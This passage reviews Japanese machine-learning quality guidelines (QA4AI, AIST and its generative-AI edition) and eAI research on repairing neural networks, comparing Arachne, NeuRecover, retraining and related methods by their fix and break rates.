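This method shows engineers more clearly than QA4AI's five parallel checklists which tasks follow from a business risk. However, it covers less of the project, since AIST leaves out organisational planning and the management of staff and resources. Komiyama and Mukaiyama found no counterpart in SQuaRE for the internal qualities concerned with analysing the problem and distributing the data. These are the qualities that replace part of the missing specification. The method is weakest at the step from internal to external quality, which, like the assurance case for foggy scenes, depends on a list of conditions that may be incomplete.

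AIST also emphasizes quality at release more than Ishikawa and Matsuno did in their proposal for continuously updated arguments. It expects monitoring and updates, but insists that a system that could endanger people reach a certain quality before it goes into use.

The first and fourth editions both state that AIST and NII, Ishikawa's employer, set up the drafting committee with experts from companies and universities. Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (2022), in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* ("Towards a systematic approach to ML quality management"), add that the committee included members from 12 companies and Tokyo University of Science, and that a task force met several times a month. The members contributed as individual engineers, not as representatives of their employers. NII's role therefore does not show what Ishikawa himself contributed, and his documented part in Japanese guidance remains his work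 on QA4AI.

### Generative AI

The AIST committee based its approach on the assumptions that developers train a model for a known purpose and that they know what kinds of output it can give. Neither holds for generative AI. *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (AIST, 2025) ("Generative AI Quality Management Guideline"), published in May 2025, explains that the company training a general model cannot know its final use. Such a model can also reproduce its training data, whereas an ordinary classifier only outputs a label.

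AIST wrote the new guideline mainly for people who build systems on somebody else's model. It sets out ten groups of qualities, from reliability and security to fairness and ease of maintenance. It then covers the parts of the system that those developers can control, including the choice of model, the standing instructions given to it, the documents it can search, and the filters on its input and output. AIST largely excludes malicious use, reasoning that a voluntary guideline has no force against people with bad intentions. The closing chapter discusses agents. The foreword no longer names NII as an organiser.

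Companies have also cited QA4AI's guidelines when discussing language models. Citadel AI (2024), which sells testing tools, cited them as its example of using benchmarks to evaluate dialogue before release. The quality assurance division of SmartHR, a Japanese software company, cited the April 2025 edition and the AIST guideline in *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a talk about what it learned from testing products that contain a language model.

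Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI objects that the consortium's criteria for such products include qualities that are extremely hard to quantify, such as ethics. He makes the objection in a working-group paper for the AI Quality Management Initiative, a Japanese group that develops AIST's approach further. He writes that teams had a usable measure of accuracy when a model forecast demand or sorted images, but the standards for judging free text are usually vague. He discusses using a language model to grade answers, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an ethical one.

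### Use, criticism and missing pass marks

The clearest official use of this guidance is in industrial plants such as refineries and chemical works. In November 2020, three government bodies, including the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), published a guideline on the reliability of AI in plant safety. It follows the structure of AIST's guideline, and the FDMA's 2021 text also cites QA4AI's. One plant owner told the drafters that such guidance was needed because, without a good way to evaluate reliability, the owner could entrust only unimportant equipment to AI, and that equipment might not need inspecting.

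Companies have used the AIST guideline too. IBM Japan built its own diagnostic framework on it and announced a commercial service in April 2021. But adoption is weak evidence that the method prevents failures. In 2022 Konishi, Oiwa and Seo wrote that their worked examples used readily available public data and mostly covered images and classification, and they asked companies for practical cases.

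In his 2023 review of the book that Ishikawa and Maruyama edited, Ishii wrote that AIST dealt with privacy and security while QA4AI did not. This is fair for the five axes, which had no separate item for either in 2022, but too broad for the guidelines as a whole. The voice-interface chapter discusses the handling of recordings and personal information, and its drafters consulted a lawyer and had one review the text. The MLSE group published a separate guideline on the security of ML systems in June 2022.

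Both sets of guidelines are voluntary, and neither sets general pass marks for all products. QA4AI leaves the acceptable level on its voice scale to each product team. AIST's levels determine how demanding the work on internal quality must be, but AIST does not assume that a single number can capture external quality. It also expects users to adapt the text to their own application. Konishi, Oiwa and Seo's reason for not prescribing methods in detail is that the right method depends on the type of learning and the use, and the techniques keep improving. A similar argument applies to thresholds, since an error rate that is tolerable in a music player could be disastrous in a braking system. The international technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems also states no exact metrics, according to the AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of AI standards.

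This gives the client and contractor from Ishikawa's 2018 interview better terms for their argument about accuracy, but no figure to settle it. Yoshiki Seo, who started the AIST project, evidently considers that a gap. In *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて* (Seo, 2025) ("On AI safety and risk management"), slides for a government meeting, he writes that businesses cannot use AI without taking risks, and he wants to create a standard for how much checking is enough. The AI Quality Management Initiative, which he chairs, had earlier been working on the contractual side of the problem. In March 2026 it published a framework that companies in an AI supply chain can use to agree on quality, with a standard sheet for recording their requirements.

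## Repairing neural networks without breaking what works

The QA4AI checklists include a check that a model has not got worse after an update. Overall accuracy is not enough to confirm this. If the old model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and the new one gets 9,100, the update may have corrected the results on 100 images and broken none, or corrected 500 and broken 400. Engineers call each of those 400 images a regression, meaning an input that the model handled correctly before the update and gets wrong after it.

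Regressions matter most in safety work, where engineers look at individual failures, decide whether each is acceptable and explain the decision to others. After the second update they have 400 new failures to look at and must recheck any part of the assurance case that relied on the old results. In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) give this reason for wanting more control over updates. Retraining offers little control because it can change any of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input.

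Ishikawa and his collaborators have worked on an alternative, the repair of deep neural networks (DNNs), which are networks with several layers of weights. In DNN repair, engineers change only selected weights of a trained network to correct particular failures.

### The eAI project

Much of this research took place in eAI, the project Ishikawa led from 2020 to 2025. According to the funder's project page, JST's *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*, the project was needed because developers of inductive software struggle to handle rare situations and to understand and fix a model's weaknesses. Some of the project's researchers worked on building human knowledge into deep learning, and others on finding the factors behind a model's quality so that engineers could check and improve it.

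JST formed eAI by merging three feasibility studies, one of them led by Yoshioka. NII led the project with the Institute of Science Tokyo, the National Cancer Center, and Hokkaido, Kyushu, Waseda and Keio universities as partners. The institutions planned to demonstrate their techniques in self-driving cars and healthcare.

### Choosing which weights to change

NeuRecover, the project's best-documented repair method, builds on an earlier one called Arachne. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, developed Arachne at KAIST, a South Korean university, as a way to patch a network until its owners could retrain it properly. They point out that a bug in ordinary code is a mistake somebody made, whereas a network's errors simply emerge from training and developers expect some of them. There is no faulty line to find, so Arachne looks for influential weights:

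1. It takes inputs that the network gets wrong and considers only the weights that feed the final layer.
2. It calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and keeps the weights with the largest effect.
3. It calculates how strongly each of these weights contributes to the output, by multiplying the weight by the signal that reaches it.
4. It selects the weights that no other weight beats on both measures.

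Arachne then searches for better values by particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one complete set of values for the selected weights. At each step, a particle is drawn towards the best set it has found so far and the best set that any particle has found. A set scores higher for fixing failures and for keeping a sample of correct answers correct. In one experiment, on a network that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Arachne cut the most frequent type of error by 27.5% without new training data.

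Six Fujitsu engineers and Ishikawa designed NeuRecover to correct a weakness in Arachne, which chooses weights by looking only at failures and so may pick weights that many correct answers also depend on. NeuRecover uses the training history to avoid such weights. Training consists of repeated passes through the data, called epochs, and developers can save a copy of the network after each one. In the experiments, NeuRecover compared the copies saved after the last two epochs to find regressed inputs, for which the network's answer had changed from right to wrong, and improved inputs, for which it had changed from wrong to right. The researchers assumed that a regressed input would be fairly easy to correct, since the network had recently got it right.

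NeuRecover selects the weights to change with this formula:

W_localized = (B_reg ∩ F_reg) ∩ W_diff \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

B and F are the sets of weights that score highly on Arachne's two measures, the effect on the error and the contribution to the output. "Reg" and "imp" refer to regressed and improved inputs, and W_diff contains the weights that changed most between the two epochs. The symbol ∩ keeps only what two sets share, and \ removes the members of the set that follows it. Suppose weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 strongly affect the results on regressed inputs, and weights 2, 3, 4 and 7 changed most. Weights 2, 3 and 4 are in both groups. If weight 4 also strongly affects the results on improved inputs, NeuRecover adjusts only 2 and 3.

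NeuRecover can adjust any fully connected layer, meaning a layer in which every neuron receives signals from every neuron in the previous one. It does not touch the convolutional layers that do much of the image processing. The swarm search is the same as Arachne's, but the researchers changed the score:

fitness = (N_patched/|I_neg| + 1) / (L(I_neg) + 1) + α · (N_intact/|I_pos| + 1) / (L(I_pos) + 1)

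The first half rises with the share of failures, I_neg, that the new weights fix and falls as the remaining error, L, grows. The second half does the same for a sample of correct answers, I_pos, using the share that stay correct. Engineers who care more about regressions can raise α. Arachne used the raw numbers of fixed and intact inputs, so its score depended heavily on how many failures and correct answers the engineers included.

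### Fixes and breakages

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on three image collections: German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. On each collection they trained an 8-layer network and the larger VGG16 and VGG19 for either five or ten epochs, giving 18 settings. They held back a fifth of the original training data for repair and measured the results on separate test images. For comparison, they used their own version of Arachne, whose code was not public, and also retrained each network from scratch with failed and correct images from the repair data added.

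They defined two main measures. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong answers that become right, and the break rate is the share of previously right answers that become wrong. Because most networks start with many more right answers than wrong ones, a small break rate can cancel out a large repair rate. For example, the VGG16 network trained for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 had 8,088 right answers and 1,912 wrong ones before repair, an accuracy of 80.9%. The counts below follow from the published rates.

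| Method | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | about 320 | about 330 | 80.8% |
| Arachne | about 209 | about 308 | 79.9% |
| Retraining | about 692 | about 409 | 83.7% |

NeuRecover's repair rate here is four times its break rate (16.7% against 4.1%), but the network still ends up slightly worse. Retraining breaks about 80 more images than NeuRecover but fixes about 370 more, which is over twice NeuRecover's total. A team that only wanted accuracy would therefore retrain. NeuRecover might suit a team that had to investigate every new failure, although giving up 370 fixes to avoid 80 investigations makes sense only if each investigation takes a lot of time or money.

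According to the paper's summary, NeuRecover often caused less than a quarter as many regressions as Arachne, and sometimes a tenth as many. The detailed results support this for half of the 18 settings. Arachne had the lower break rate in six of the others, including four of the six traffic-sign settings. Some of NeuRecover's best scores also come from repairing very little. On CIFAR-10 with the 8-layer network and five epochs, its break rate was 0.09% against Arachne's 15%, but it fixed only about six of some 3,200 failures. Its more consistent advantage is avoiding severe regressions. Arachne broke more than 20% of the right answers in every VGG19 setting, and almost 40% in the worst, while NeuRecover stayed below 10% throughout.

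Retraining produced the more accurate network in all nine settings for which the paper gives figures, and had the lower break rate in three.

The training history seems to have contributed less than the new scoring formula. When the researchers replaced NeuRecover's formula with Arachne's, the break rate rose in eight of nine settings, for example from 4.1% to 18.7% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. When they stopped protecting the weights that matter to improved inputs, it rose in seven. When they ignored how much each weight had changed, it rose in only five and fell in the other four.

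The case for NeuRecover is stronger when engineers want to fix one type of failure. The researchers targeted cats misclassified as dogs and shirts misclassified as T-shirts, and raised α from 1 to 5. In all six settings, NeuRecover broke at most about 2% of right answers, and at most a quarter as many as retraining did. But it fixed only 2% to 12% of the targeted failures. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it fixed about 16 of 339 and broke 40 right answers. Retraining fixed about 59 and broke 400, and Arachne fixed about 113 and broke 301.

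Whether 16 fixes justify 40 breakages depends on what the images show. Tokui and colleagues discussed this with practitioners from more than ten companies at an informal workshop, and all agreed that some failures matter more than others. Two examples are misreading a stop sign and mistaking some other sign for "go ahead". But NeuRecover's score gives every fix the same value.

### Trying to avoid every regression

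Many of Fujitsu's customers are not IT specialists and may expect an update to leave working functions intact, as it would in conventional software. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to meet this expectation, first presented in 2023. Ishikawa was again the only author from outside Fujitsu. The model sorted car pictures into seven classes for a possible security application, using 10,186 images the company had collected. Nobody had recorded the training history, so the team used NeuRecoverLite, a simplified version of NeuRecover that chooses which weights to change by comparing inputs the model misclassified with those it classified correctly.

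They tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. In some, any candidate repair that caused even one regression on the sampled images scored zero. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not prevent every regression. For pictures of the front or back of a car, they prevented every regression but made few repairs. When they required no regressions in either the training or the test data, the number of repairs fell to about zero or one, and sometimes the search returned almost the original weights.

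To protect more images, the team doubled the sample of correct answers from 500 to 1,000, but regressions increased. They attribute this to the scoring formula, which multiplies the share of intact answers by α. With α set to 6, one regression lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012, in a sample of 500 images, but by only 0.006 in a sample of 1,000, so the search is more likely to accept it.

The team chose their settings by hand and reported the cases with the fewest regressions on the test images. An engineer who had to choose settings in advance should expect worse results. Nakagawa and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee there will be no regressions on unknown data, but they still see value in preventing them on known data, because a customer may at least want assurance that known problems are gone.

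### Risk levels and controllers

Later eAI research took into account that some failures matter more than others. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) presented DistrRep, which uses risk levels that partners in the car industry assigned to each kind of misclassification. Failing to recognise a pedestrian could therefore count for more than a harmless confusion. DistrRep finds the best fix for each critical misclassification separately, then combines the fixes into one network according to their risk. On three networks and a set of driving images, it was more effective than retraining and than repair methods that ignored risk. This brings repair closer to safety engineering, but the outcome depends on risk levels that people have to choose and justify.

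These methods all work on networks that assign one label to an image. *Filter-based Repair of Semantic Segmentation in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2025 study by Schneider and others that Ishikawa Lab lists among its key papers, deals with networks that label every pixel, for instance as road or pedestrian. Repairing such a network can correct some pixels in an image while making others wrong.

Networks that control machines pose a different difficulty, because their individual decisions have no correct label. An engineer can't tell whether one small acceleration by a car's cruise control was right, only whether the car kept a safe distance over a period of driving. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, borrow a technique for finding bugs in ordinary code. SpectAcle runs a set of tests and records which weights most influenced the controller's decisions. It then ranks weights as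 most suspicious if they were often influential in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. A version that gives extra importance to decisions made just before the failure usually did better.

The researchers created 6,067 faulty controllers by altering one to five weights in working ones. The controllers ran simulated systems: cruise control, an engine's fuel mixture, a steam condenser and a water tank. According to the paper's abstract, SpectAcle can detect most of the faults, but how many it finds depends on how many suspect weights an engineer examines. Averaged over suspect lists containing up to a fifth of all weights, one of the better versions found between 15% and 61% of the altered weights, depending on the system. Random guessing found about 10%.

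Lyu and colleagues then repaired 12 of the faulty controllers. Eleven then passed all 100 of their tests, and the other improved from 53% to 82%. The conditions were favourable because the repair search was aimed at passing the same 100 tests that had located the faults. For each controller, the researchers also picked the shortest list of suspect weights that contained every altered one, which they could do only because they had altered the weights themselves. An engineer with a badly trained controller would not know which list to pick, and the fault might involve far more than five weights.

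### Retests, large models and products

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods under the same conditions. Most of its authors are at Tianjin University, though one, Jianjun Zhao, also worked on SpectAcle. NeuRecover ran on three of the study's five combinations of data and network, and it broke more correct predictions than Arachne on all three. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 test images, NeuRecover fixed about 47 predictions and broke about 69, while Arachne fixed about 37 and broke about 38. However, the two studies used different versions of Arachne. The 2025 study tested a later one that takes correct answers into account when choosing which weights to change, which removes the weakness that NeuRecover was meant to correct.

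Their comparison with fine-tuning is less favorable to NeuRecover. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, so it is gentler than the retraining from scratch in the 2022 experiments. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes a network on extra images that resemble its failures, broke fewer images than NeuRecover in all three cases and fixed more in two of them. Careful fine-tuning is therefore a better first step than NeuRecover for engineers who want few regressions.

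No method in the comparison did well on everything. In only 11 of 63 cases did a method fix more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and ten of those involved retraining the whole network or fine-tuning it. One way to reduce the side effects, found by You and colleagues, is to keep the old network as well as the repaired one and combine their answers, for instance by averaging their confidence. This means running two networks, which a car or a small device may not have the computing power to do.

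None of these experiments repaired a large language model. All 16 methods in the comparison were designed or implemented for classifying images, and they became less effective as the networks grew. On the largest network, which has 249 layers and sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, Arachne fixed 0.34% of the errors. NeuRecover could not run on it because the researchers had downloaded the network already trained and had no copies from earlier epochs.

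The published experiments also did not test repair on products in use. Fujitsu's car-image study was an internal proof of concept, and SpectAcle's controllers ran in simulation. *ArchRepair* (2021), which describes a method from the Kyushu University side of the project, reports repairing a "deployed" network, but this was a standard test model. You and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said they did not use repair methods, partly because they doubted the methods worked and partly because they feared side effects. Developers who build on another company's language model face a more basic obstacle, because they rarely have its training history and cannot change its weights if they reach it over the internet.
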